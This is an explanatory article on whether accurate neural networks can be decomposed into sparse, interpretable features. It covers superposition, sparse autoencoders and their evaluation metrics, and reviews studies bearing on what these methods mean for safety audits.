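# Whether accurate neural networks can be broken down into sparse, interpretable features, and what this means for auditing them

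## What it means to decompose a network into sparse features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. A layer's activation is the list it produces for a given input. If the list has d numbers, the activation is a point in d-dimensional space. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are accurate enough, but it does not require the intermediate activations to be arranged in a way that a person can interpret.

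Sparse interpretability is a family of methods for reading a network's activations. These methods assume that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a much longer list, and that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a red border or a car ahead. The weight shows how strongly that feature is present. If this worked for a driving model, a safety auditor could check what the model had detected in a scene as well as whether it braked. The auditor can't tell from a network's accuracy whether these methods will work on it.

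### From neurons to directions

A neuron is one entry in the activation. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one recognisable property, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

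A polysemantic neuron responds to several features (properties of the input that the network represents and can use), but the network may still represent those features separately. For example, if a layer has two neurons that each respond to a different feature, rotating the space by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The features still lie along two perpendicular directions, and rotating back restores them exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) uses this case to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes. Rotation doesn't change the angles between feature directions, which is why sparse methods look for directions that may point anywhere.

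Behind that search stands the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation h for an input x is approximately

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + f₃(x)w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed direction and each f(x) is the strength of one feature in that input. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, also gave a structural reason to expect directions. Most of a layer's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. A feature stored in some other way would take more than one.

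The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept is best represented by a direction, from a weak version, in which only some concepts are. They find support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Because sparse methods rely on the hypothesis, they are subject to the same limit.

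### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

A space with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

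An example with three features shows why this works and where it fails. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, and the directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2) and w₃ = (−½, −√3/2) represent a red-bordered sign, a car ahead and a wet road. Each direction has length one and any two are 120 degrees apart, so their inner product is −½. We read a feature by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero. The function that sets negative values to zero is called the ReLU, and it is the most common nonlinearity in neural networks.

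| Features present | Activation | Raw readings (sign, car, wet) | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Sign and car | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Sign, car and wet road | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the overlap produces only negative readings for the other two, which clipping removes. When two are present, each lowers the other's reading by half a unit, so both read at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so a scene with a sign, a car and a wet road gives exactly the same activation as an empty dry road. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell the two scenes apart.

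The half-strength case is a different sort of failure because the layer has kept information that the simple readout fails to recover. Only one combination of at most two of these directions, w₁ + w₂, gives the point (½, √3/2), so a procedure that searched for the sum with the fewest terms would recover both features at full strength.

Training can settle on an arrangement in which features sometimes cancel because rare features seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features stored in one number, one as +1 and the other as −1, each present independently with probability p. The features cancel only when both are present, so the total expected squared error is 2p². Keeping one feature and dropping the other gives an error of p. At p = 0.01, storing both gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01, which is fifty times smaller. However, the calculation assumes the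 features are independent, and road hazards tend to occur together.

Toy networks show that superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones, and four years later Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, and the methods described next can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

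### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, researchers have to find those directions from the activations alone. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, calling it sparse coding or dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues applied this approach to language models with the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) did the same. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rebuild the original network's activations while that network's weights stay fixed.

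1. The encoder takes an activation h, multiplies it by a matrix U with many more rows than h has entries, and adds a bias b. The result is one number for each latent, a latent being one unit of the SAE's wide middle layer.
2. A sparsity rule turns most of those numbers off. In the original design a ReLU clips the negative ones and a penalty during training pushes the rest towards zero. In the TopK design the SAE keeps the k largest and sets all others to zero. Call the surviving list z.
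3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz + c. The columns of D are the dictionary, one direction per latent, and c is a fixed offset.
4. The loss compares the two and adds the penalty: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …). Training adjusts U, b, D and c to lower it. The bracketed sum is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. TopK needs no such term.

The penalty sums the sizes of the latents because the sum provides a gradient to train on. Counting the active latents would seem more natural, but the count doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient. With the sum, an SAE could halve every z and double every column of D to get the same reconstruction at half the penalty, so designers hold the columns to length one. Even then, the penalty pushes the strength of a latent below its proper value, a bias known as shrinkage.

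The encoder is deliberately crude because Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger, iterative search might recover features that the network itself cannot access. As a result, an SAE can misread overlapping features in much the same way as the clipped readout does in the half-strength case.

Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. For images, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports SAEs that expand 768 dimensions to 49,152 latents, with k set at 64, 128 or 256 in the TopK versions. Large dictionaries can contain many dead latents, which never fire. Shi and colleagues summarise TopK experiments by Gao and colleagues in which up to 90 percent of latents were dead at large widths without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7 percent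 were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

These steps leave the latents unlabeled. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description.

The 120-degree example also exposes a weakness in the loss. Since w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, an SAE with a spare latent pointing along −w₃ can rebuild the sign-and-car activation with that one latent at strength 1, instead of two latents each at strength 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but using one latent halves the penalty. The loss therefore favours a latent for "sign and car together", which leaves the "sign" latent off in a scene that contains a sign. An auditor watching the "sign" latent would conclude that the model had missed the sign. Researchers have found a closely related problem in language models, which they call absorption, where a specific latent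 replaces a general one in some contexts.

Later designs address particular faults of this kind. TopK removes shrinkage and fixes the number of active latents directly, but it uses as many for an empty road as for a crowded junction. The Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of the dictionary, starting with the first few latents and moving to larger sets that include them. Each portion must reconstruct the activation on its own, so the early latents have to stay general. Shi and colleagues report that on the language model Gemma-2-2B, this cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, by two percentage points. The archetypal SAE, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds each dictionary direction as a weighted average of real activations, to keep the dictionary close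 to the data and make it more consistent across training runs.

### Three tests that can disagree

To call a network sparsely interpretable at some layer is to make three claims, and each needs its own test:

- A few directions from the dictionary rebuild the activation.
- The network still behaves the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one.
- The directions mean something: a person can say what makes each latent fire, and changing the latent has the effect that the description predicts.

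Bricken and colleagues set out similar criteria in 2023. Each criterion is easy to meet on its own. The neuron axes reconstruct every activation, and therefore preserve the network's behaviour, exactly, but they use all d directions. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the training set uses only one direction at a time, but it doesn't explain anything.

Less contrived failures are common. Squared error weights a direction by how much it varies, regardless of its effect on the output. For example, suppose overall brightness accounts for 99 percent of the variation in a layer of a driving model, and the presence of a pedestrian for 1 percent. An SAE that captured only brightness would explain 99 percent of the variance, but a car running on the rebuilt activations would not stop for the pedestrian. In 2024 experiments described by Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues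 found that a standard SAE placed 593 latents around one high-variance direction, even though disturbing that direction barely affected the model's output. An SAE with a loss based partly on the output placed two there.

Preserving a network's behaviour doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only to keep the network's output unchanged, different random starting points produced different latents, and the computation took different routes through the network. It is hard to treat any one of these dictionaries as the list of features the network uses.

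A neuron can also have a clear meaning but almost no effect on the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues on neurons that detect French text. Ablating one (setting it to zero or to its average) raised the loss by 8 percent in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion. "Detects French" is a fair description in both models, but in the larger one it explains little about how the network gets its results.

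The clearest evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features comes from artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 chosen directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more frequent than others. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four reached about 71 percent explained variance, but three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43 percent. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent, which is a problem for audits that look for rare hazards. Artificial data lacks the structure of real activations, so these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to real networks, but the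 experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove a dictionary is correct.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) reports better results. It used a single SAE, trained on a fixed vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), to edit individual patches in both classification and segmentation without retraining the network. This is evidence on the second half of the meaning test, which concerns effects, though the demonstrations are qualitative.

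All three tests are also matters of degree. With a k of 256, a decomposition describes each 768-entry activation using 256 of 49,152 latents. That is about 0.5% of the latents, but a person reading the decomposition would still face a third as many numbers as the activation contains.

### Existence, ordinary training and detection

Three questions about accurate networks tend to run together in this field, and they call for different evidence.

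One question is whether an accurate network can resist sparse decomposition. Constructing one such network would settle it. Elhage and colleagues noted that applying an invertible linear map M to a word embedding, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different axes. This shows that a network's outputs only loosely constrain its interior, but the new model can still be decomposed sparsely, because each direction w becomes Mw and the sum has no more terms than before. However, M can push the directions so close together that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has trouble separating them.

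No construction can show whether ordinary training produces such networks, so the question needs experiments. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* reports results from 64 small vision transformers trained on traffic-sign images. Weight decay, a routine setting that penalises large weights, had the most influence on how SAEs behaved. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of latents when weight decay was below roughly 0.01, and diverse latents appeared above that value. Representation geometry, the way activations are arranged in their space, can therefore change a great deal within the range of settings that engineers use. This comparison bears on the question about accurate networks only so far as the networks on both sides of the threshold read signs equally well.

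An auditor has one trained network and no list of its true features to check results against. An SAE returns latents whether or not the network has sparse features, and a poor result may be due to the SAE rather than a lack of such features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE suits a particular arrangement of concepts. ReLU SAEs need a flat boundary between one concept and the rest, while TopK SAEs need concepts that differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* shows that, even in idealised theory, SAEs generally fail to recover the true features in full unless those features are extremely sparse.

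A high interpretability score gives an auditor only weak grounds for saying that an SAE's dictionary is the network's own. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with some components held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on targeted edits, compared with 0.72. This doesn't prove that training the directions adds nothing, because in the least constrained version each direction could still turn about 37 degrees from its random start, which is real freedom in a space of thousands of dimensions.

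## Why equal accuracy does not fix what is inside a network

A training loss scores only a network's outputs, so many different networks can score equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Models can fit a dataset about equally well yet differ in which variables matter. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the same problem in modern training pipelines and called it underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in their random seed and found that the networks had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data but behaved differently on data chosen to stress them.

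A tester could still tell those networks apart with the right inputs. Two networks can also give the same output on every possible input and still differ inside, which is a harder case for sparse methods.

### Inserting a matrix and undoing it

Elhage and colleagues described applying a linear map to word embeddings and undoing it in the weights that follow. The same change works at other points where one layer produces an activation h with a linear step and the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W. Someone who can edit the weights can make the first layer produce Mh instead, where M is an invertible matrix, and replace W with WM⁻¹. The result is still Wh, because WM⁻¹Mh = Wh.

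1. Choose any invertible matrix B and change the first layer's weights so that it writes Bh instead of h.
2. Replace the next layer's weights W with WB⁻¹.
3. The next layer now computes WB⁻¹Bh, which equals Wh. Everything after it stays the same, including the outputs and the accuracy.

When h comes straight out of a ReLU, changing the earlier weights can reorder or rescale the neurons, but it can't produce Bh for a general B, so the editor has to add B as a separate linear layer.

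As with word embeddings, applying B preserves a sparse code, because if h = Dz with k nonzero entries in z, then Bh = (BD)z, with the same z. But B changes the angles between directions unless it is a rotation (perhaps combined with a reflection or a uniform rescaling).

Suppose B has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), and the original layer represents a red-bordered sign along (1, 0) and a car ahead along (0, 1). Multiplying by B leaves the sign's direction at (1, 0) but moves the car's to (1, 0.1). The angle between them falls from 90 degrees to less than six, with a cosine of 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

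Suppose an SAE uses one latent for both features, whose dictionary direction lies halfway between theirs, along (1, 0.05). The table shows what happens to three scenes in that reconstruction and in the next layer, which applies B⁻¹.

| Scene | Original activation | After B | Rebuilt from one latent | Next layer's reading (sign, car) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.998, 0.050) | 0.5, 0.5 |
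| Car | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (1.002, 0.050) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Sign and car | (1, 1) | (2, 0.1) | (2, 0.1) | 1, 1 |

With the single latent, the next layer can no longer distinguish a sign from a car, even though the squared error is only about a quarter of one percent of the squared length of either activation. B⁻¹ has rows (1, −10) and (0, 10), so it multiplies any error in the second number by ten. Replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones and comparing the outputs would reveal the fault.

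An analyst can sometimes repair this kind of damage by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. If the sign and the car occur independently and vary by the same amount, whitening makes their directions perpendicular again. Real features seldom meet these conditions, and there may be more features than dimensions, in which case their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Whether an SAE can find the sparse code then depends on how similar the directions have become and how many features are active at once.

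The scramble also changes what an ablation does. In the original network, setting the first neuron to zero removes the sign and leaves the car. In the scrambled network, the same edit turns (2, 0.1) into (0, 0.1), which the next layer decodes as a car at strength 1 and a sign at strength −1. Before the edit, the two networks gave the same output on every input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) treats this freedom as a gauge ambiguity, a term from physics for a change of description that leaves every measurable quantity unchanged. Thomas argues that an edit to a mechanism should mean the same thing whatever coordinates the network uses. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but the two-neuron example shows why an ablation on raw neurons fails that standard.

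### A change that one matrix cannot undo

A nonlinear change can remove the linear sparse code itself. For example, we could rotate each activation in the original two-neuron layer by 90 degrees per unit of its length. Rotation doesn't change the length, so later layers can measure it and rotate the activation back, and no information is lost.

A sign at strength 1 moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and at strength 2 it moves from (2, 0) to (−2, 0). A car at strength 1 moves from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The activations for a sign at strength 2 and a car at strength 1 now point the same way, so no readout along a fixed direction can separate them. Activations also no longer add. A scene with both at strength 1 gives roughly (−1.40, 0.19), while the sum of the two separate activations is (−1, 1). An SAE could still cover the resulting spirals with many latents, each correct for a narrow range of strengths,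 but counting them would reveal little about how many features the layer holds.

Undoing the twist takes capacity that undoing B did not. The later layers have to compute a length, find the sine and cosine of an angle, and multiply. A ReLU network can only approximate those operations with straight segments, so it needs more units as the required precision rises. A layer of 768 numbers twisted in pairs would need 384 such circuits, and the earlier layers would need similar machinery to apply the twist. A network without spare capacity would lose accuracy. A twist at the last hidden layer can't be undone, because only a linear readout follows it.

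The twist illustrates what can exist, but there is no evident reason for ordinary training to favour it, because it uses capacity without improving any output.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to split one concept across several disconnected mechanisms (fracture) and let mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other (entanglement). They call this a fractured entangled representation. They call the ideal opposite a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent mechanisms do not interfere.

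Each of these networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network over every pixel produces the whole picture. Recording one hidden neuron's activation over every pixel produces another image, which shows everything that neuron does. Nobody can do this for a language model because it has far too many possible inputs.

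Half of the comparison came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the weights of the networks that drew the pictures and gradually added neurons and connections. There was no target image, and visitors chose whatever looked interesting.

The other half came from gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The evolved networks were irregular graphs in which connections skipped layers and neurons used a mixture of functions such as sines and Gaussians. When the team re-randomised the skull network's weights and trained it by gradient descent with its original wiring, all three attempts got stuck. So, to make the comparison fair, they converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered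 one that computes exactly the same output. They sorted its neurons into layers by what each needed as input, kept each neuron's function, and added neurons that copy a value forward wherever a connection had skipped a layer.

They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights for 100,000 steps on all the pixels of the evolved picture. The resulting picture looked the same as the original. Because both networks had the same architecture, gradient descent could in principle have reached the evolved solution.

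The neuron images differ greatly between the two networks. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of its neuron images are distinct, and the rest are copies. In the trained skull network, the neuron images are irregular, high-frequency patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

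The team also varied single weights across a range of values and redrew the image each time. In the evolved skull, one weight opens the mouth and another produces a wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained networks, changing one weight mostly smears the image or alters several things together, such as the apple's size and its stem.

All this evidence comes from visual inspection of three images (the skull, a butterfly and the apple). The printed sweeps are only a selection, but the full set is public.

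Nobody fitted a sparse dictionary to either kind of network, so the study also didn't measure sparse interpretability directly. The neurons may look messy only because the features lie along other axes. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they replotted the trained skull network's activations along their principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation. The result was slightly tidier, but still much less tidy than the evolved network's. Second, they swept groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of perpendicular axes, and the contrast between the networks remained. These checks make a hidden rotation unlikely, but they don't cover a skewed change like B or a dictionary with more directions than neurons, such as an SAE would supply.

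### Objections, replies and later tests

One objection is that these networks draw only one picture, and a large model trained on far more varied data may organise itself differently. The paper treats the picture as a stand-in for the whole of a model's behaviour, and cites inconsistencies in large models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. A 2025 image generator from OpenAI could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

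That is weak evidence about internals, because a single shared adding mechanism could also fail on geese if the earlier layers gave it worse inputs. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but the researchers concede that they can't tell whether its internals became unified or its training data covered more cases.

They also cite studies of models' internals, including one which found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares, where a person would use one general rule. This supports the idea of fracture, but the researchers who analysed the model could still read those rules. A fractured network may therefore still break down into recognisable pieces, but an auditor would have many more of them to check, and a rule found in one context might not apply in the next.

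A second objection is that the unusual mixture of neuron functions may have caused the disorder. The team repeated the training with standard ReLU networks on all three images, and the disorder remained. The neurons showed skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancelled out by the final layer.

Human selection is harder to dismiss. People chose the evolved networks over many generations and may have favoured pictures that varied in pleasing ways, so the tidy internals could be a product of their taste. The targets also favour evolution, since each is a picture that an evolved network had already found a compact way to draw. The paper responds that it claims only that a better-organised solution exists and gradient descent missed it, not that Picbreeder is a better training method. It also cites a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT, given Picbreeder images as explicit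 targets and no human guidance, produced much more bloated networks. This suggests that the tidy internals came more from the open-ended search, and the people steering it, than from the evolutionary algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing in place of people. It might have helped to separate the effect of the search from that of human choices, but it aimed to recreate the conditions of the original site, not the quality of its representations.

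Later experiments have weakened the idea that gradient descent must produce fractured representations. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the specialised part of the evolved wiring, trained the remaining weights from scratch, and got partly organised neurons, many of them symmetric. They then pruned one network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retraining the rest, and clearer, more symmetric features appeared.

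Each network's score was the share of its weights that could be disturbed while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored zero at the same number of weights. The score peaked at a particular depth for each image and fell quickly on either side. The score is an imperfect measure because a network that hardly responded to its weights would also do well.

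Do and colleagues also trained one network to draw all three pictures, and the clean structure disappeared. This is weak evidence against the hope that more data alone will unify a network, since the three pictures were unrelated and had few regularities in common.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training loss instead. They trained a small autoencoder alongside the main network and penalised the main network for activity that the autoencoder couldn't compress. On the butterfly, this gave nearly the same picture with visibly more regular neurons. They also tested the method on a two-layer transformer learning division modulo 97. Without the penalty, the transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve unseen problems. With it, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps to solve them. The butterfly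 is better evidence that equal accuracy does not fix a network's internals, because the transformer's accuracy on unseen problems changed along with its internals.

Two networks that agree on every input can still differ inside, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function |x| to give one reason why that difference matters. A network built by hand can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with both halves feeding into one shared slope. A network of the same size trained on examples fits the same V shape, but usually without that shared structure.

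The experimenters retrained both kinds of network on positive inputs only, changing the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 and back for 20 rounds, and measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less, as long as the slope changed in small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't fit their symmetric design, they forgot more than the trained ones. The evolved Picbreeder networks also forgot less than their trained copies, until the experimenters added spare neurons to them. A safety auditor who approves a driving model based on its outputs has therefore learned little about how it will behave after the next update.

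Lehman and Stanley were also authors of the original study and worked on the autoencoder paper, so only the pruning experiments come from a separate team. All of these networks are small, and the follow-up network closest to a modern language model is the two-layer transformer.

### When training does recover the underlying factors

A rival line of theory predicts that networks trained on the same task have much more in common internally. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, assume that each image is generated by a set of hidden factors, such as whether an elephant is present. They argue that a network trained to classify the images recovers those factors up to a linear transformation. If the factors are also sparse, sparse coding can then separate them, leaving only their order undetermined.

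The reason a classifier constrains its own internals is easiest to see by comparing two of them. The last layer scores class i by an inner product wᵢ·y, where y is the final hidden activation. Leaving constant offsets aside, the difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their predicted probabilities. Suppose a second network, with activation y′ and class weights w′, gives the same probabilities on every input. Then for every pair of classes

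(wᵢ − wⱼ)·y = (w′ᵢ − w′ⱼ)·y′

If the differences wᵢ − wⱼ span the whole space, these equations can be solved for y to give y = Ay′ for some fixed matrix A, so the two networks' final activations can differ only by a linear map. A similar argument, with the true factors in place of the second network, appears in identifiability theory, the study of when data determine a model's hidden variables.

This result requires equal probabilities, whereas accuracy depends only on which class is ranked first. It applies to the final hidden layer and does not constrain earlier layers. It also requires enough classes, because a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes and 768 numbers in its last hidden layer has class differences that span at most 42 dimensions, leaving at least 726 unconstrained. A is the same kind of freedom as B. The theory allows the stretched dictionary with a cosine of 0.995, so sparse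 coding must handle it.

The full argument depends on several assumptions, and road scenes strain most of them.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The data determine the factors that generated them | A van hides a pedestrian, so scenes with and without the pedestrian give the same image |
| Every factor matters to the task | A sign classifier can ignore the weather and lose nothing |
| Training reaches the best possible solution | Real training stops early, on limited data, with some error left |
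| The factors are sparse | Brightness and the car's own speed have some value in every frame |
| Different factors give different activations | With more factors than dimensions, some combinations cancel, as the sign, car and wet road did earlier |

Klindt and colleagues call the idea of a true generating process "somewhat controversial", and say the argument also works if the factors are properties extracted from the data. The second assumption is the most worrying for an auditor. The theory guarantees recovery only of what the training task rewards, so it does not cover a hazard that the labels never depended on.

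The Picbreeder results don't refute this theory. Those networks predict three colour values instead of choosing among many classes, and only the pixel's coordinates vary within one fixed picture. The width of the skull's mouth never changes in the training data, so there was no such factor to recover. The evolved network has that factor because people bred the skull through a long line of varying pictures. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on examples in which the mouth opens and closes could help, but they worry about subjects where such examples are scarce.

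Real networks show some of the predicted linearity. Klindt and colleagues took a standard vision transformer and added its activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to its activation for a picture of both. The effect held across ten such examples and was absent when they added the raw pixels instead. Ten examples of two prominent objects are limited evidence about scenes as complex as a crowded junction, but they suggest that the representations in trained networks are far from arbitrary.

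*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the linear representation hypothesis to make predictions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes. One surprising prediction is that a general feature that splits into specific ones as the SAE grows should eventually return in a still larger SAE. The researchers found cases of this in language models, which is hard to explain if SAEs merely impose their own structure on the activations. But those SAEs all describe the same activations. To find out how far accuracy constrains features, researchers would have to match SAE features across separately trained networks that perform equally well.

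## How a sparse decomposition is scored, and what the scores miss

Before researchers can match features across networks, they need to know whether an SAE has found the features in a single network. They judge this using scores that each test part of the claim that a few meaningful directions can reconstruct a network's activations and preserve its behaviour. Several of these scores can be high even when the SAE, or the network itself, has learned very little.

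### Reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error from guessing the average activation h̄ every time:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The score weights each direction by how much it varies, which is why an SAE could explain 99 percent of the variance in the earlier brightness example and still lose the pedestrian. It also ignores how many latents the SAE used, so researchers report it next to the average number of active latents, which they call L0:

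L0 = mean, over inputs, of the number of latents with z ≠ 0

L0 counts a barely active latent the same as a strong one, and averaging it can hide large differences between inputs. An average L0 of 64 could come from 64 active latents in every road scene, or from 20 in nine out of ten scenes and 460 in the rest, which are probably the scenes an auditor most wants to examine.

The third basic score is the share of dead latents:

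dead share = (latents that fire less often than a cut-off) / (all latents)

Korznikov and colleagues count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million activations. Only 0.1 percent of the latents in their trained SAEs were dead, but the share was also low when the decoder was fixed at random values (0.5 percent) or the encoder was (1 percent). A low share therefore doesn't show that the latents mean anything. A high share is ambiguous too. A vision transformer that cuts each image into 196 patches produces a million activations from about 5,100 images. A latent for a hazard that appears on one patch in one image out of 10,000 would fire about once in two million activations, so it would count as dead.

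### Effective dimension

The participation ratio describes the activations themselves, before anyone trains an SAE. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1 this gives 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, but here the activations vary mostly along one dimension, so the result is the same as if they varied equally along two.

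A layer with a low ratio can still have many features. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored five features in a layer of two numbers, where the ratio can't exceed 2. Networks with identical outputs can also have different ratios. In the sign-and-car example, if the two features vary independently and equally, the ratio is 2 in the original layer and about 1.005 after the matrix B, although the two networks agree on every input. An analyst can infer from a low ratio that a few directions will dominate the squared error, but not whether a sparse code exists.

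### Loss recovery

Loss recovery tests how well the SAE's reconstructions preserve the network's behaviour. Researchers run the network once unchanged, once with the layer's activations set to zero, and once with the reconstructions in place of the activations.

loss recovery = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has a loss of 0.20. Replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 3.20, while replacing them with their reconstructions raises it to 0.50. Recovery is (3.20 − 0.50) / (3.20 − 0.20), or 90 percent, yet the loss with reconstructions is two and a half times the original. If the loss is cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct sign), that typical probability has fallen from about 82 percent to 61 percent.

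The score is inflated because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much. If the researchers instead replaced each activation with the layer's average, and the loss rose only to 0.80, the same SAE would score (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 50 percent. A recovery figure therefore means little without the three losses used to calculate it.

The 0.30 increase in loss is also an average. It could be spread evenly over all scenes, or it could come from 5 percent of scenes whose loss rises by 6, where the classifier would give the correct sign a probability of about 0.2 percent. An auditor would need the loss for each kind of scene, especially the rare ones.

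Definitions of the score also vary between papers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the rise in loss when reconstructions replace the activations, divided by the rise when zeros replace them. That ratio is the share of performance lost, 10 percent in this example, so the share recovered is one minus the ratio. The paper also notes that the score only makes sense for a trained network, because a random network has a very poor loss whichever activations it uses and so has no performance to recover.

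### What a latent responds to, and what it misses

For language models, researchers usually score a latent's interpretability by having one model describe the latent and another use the description to predict where it fires. Korznikov and colleagues test each latent on 50 sequences that activate it and 50 random sequences that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would get about 0.5.

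Vision researchers often use a monosemanticity score, which needs no descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced it as a weighted average of the similarity between images:

monosemanticity = (sum of aₙ aₘ sₙₘ) / (sum of aₙ aₘ), over all pairs of different images n and m

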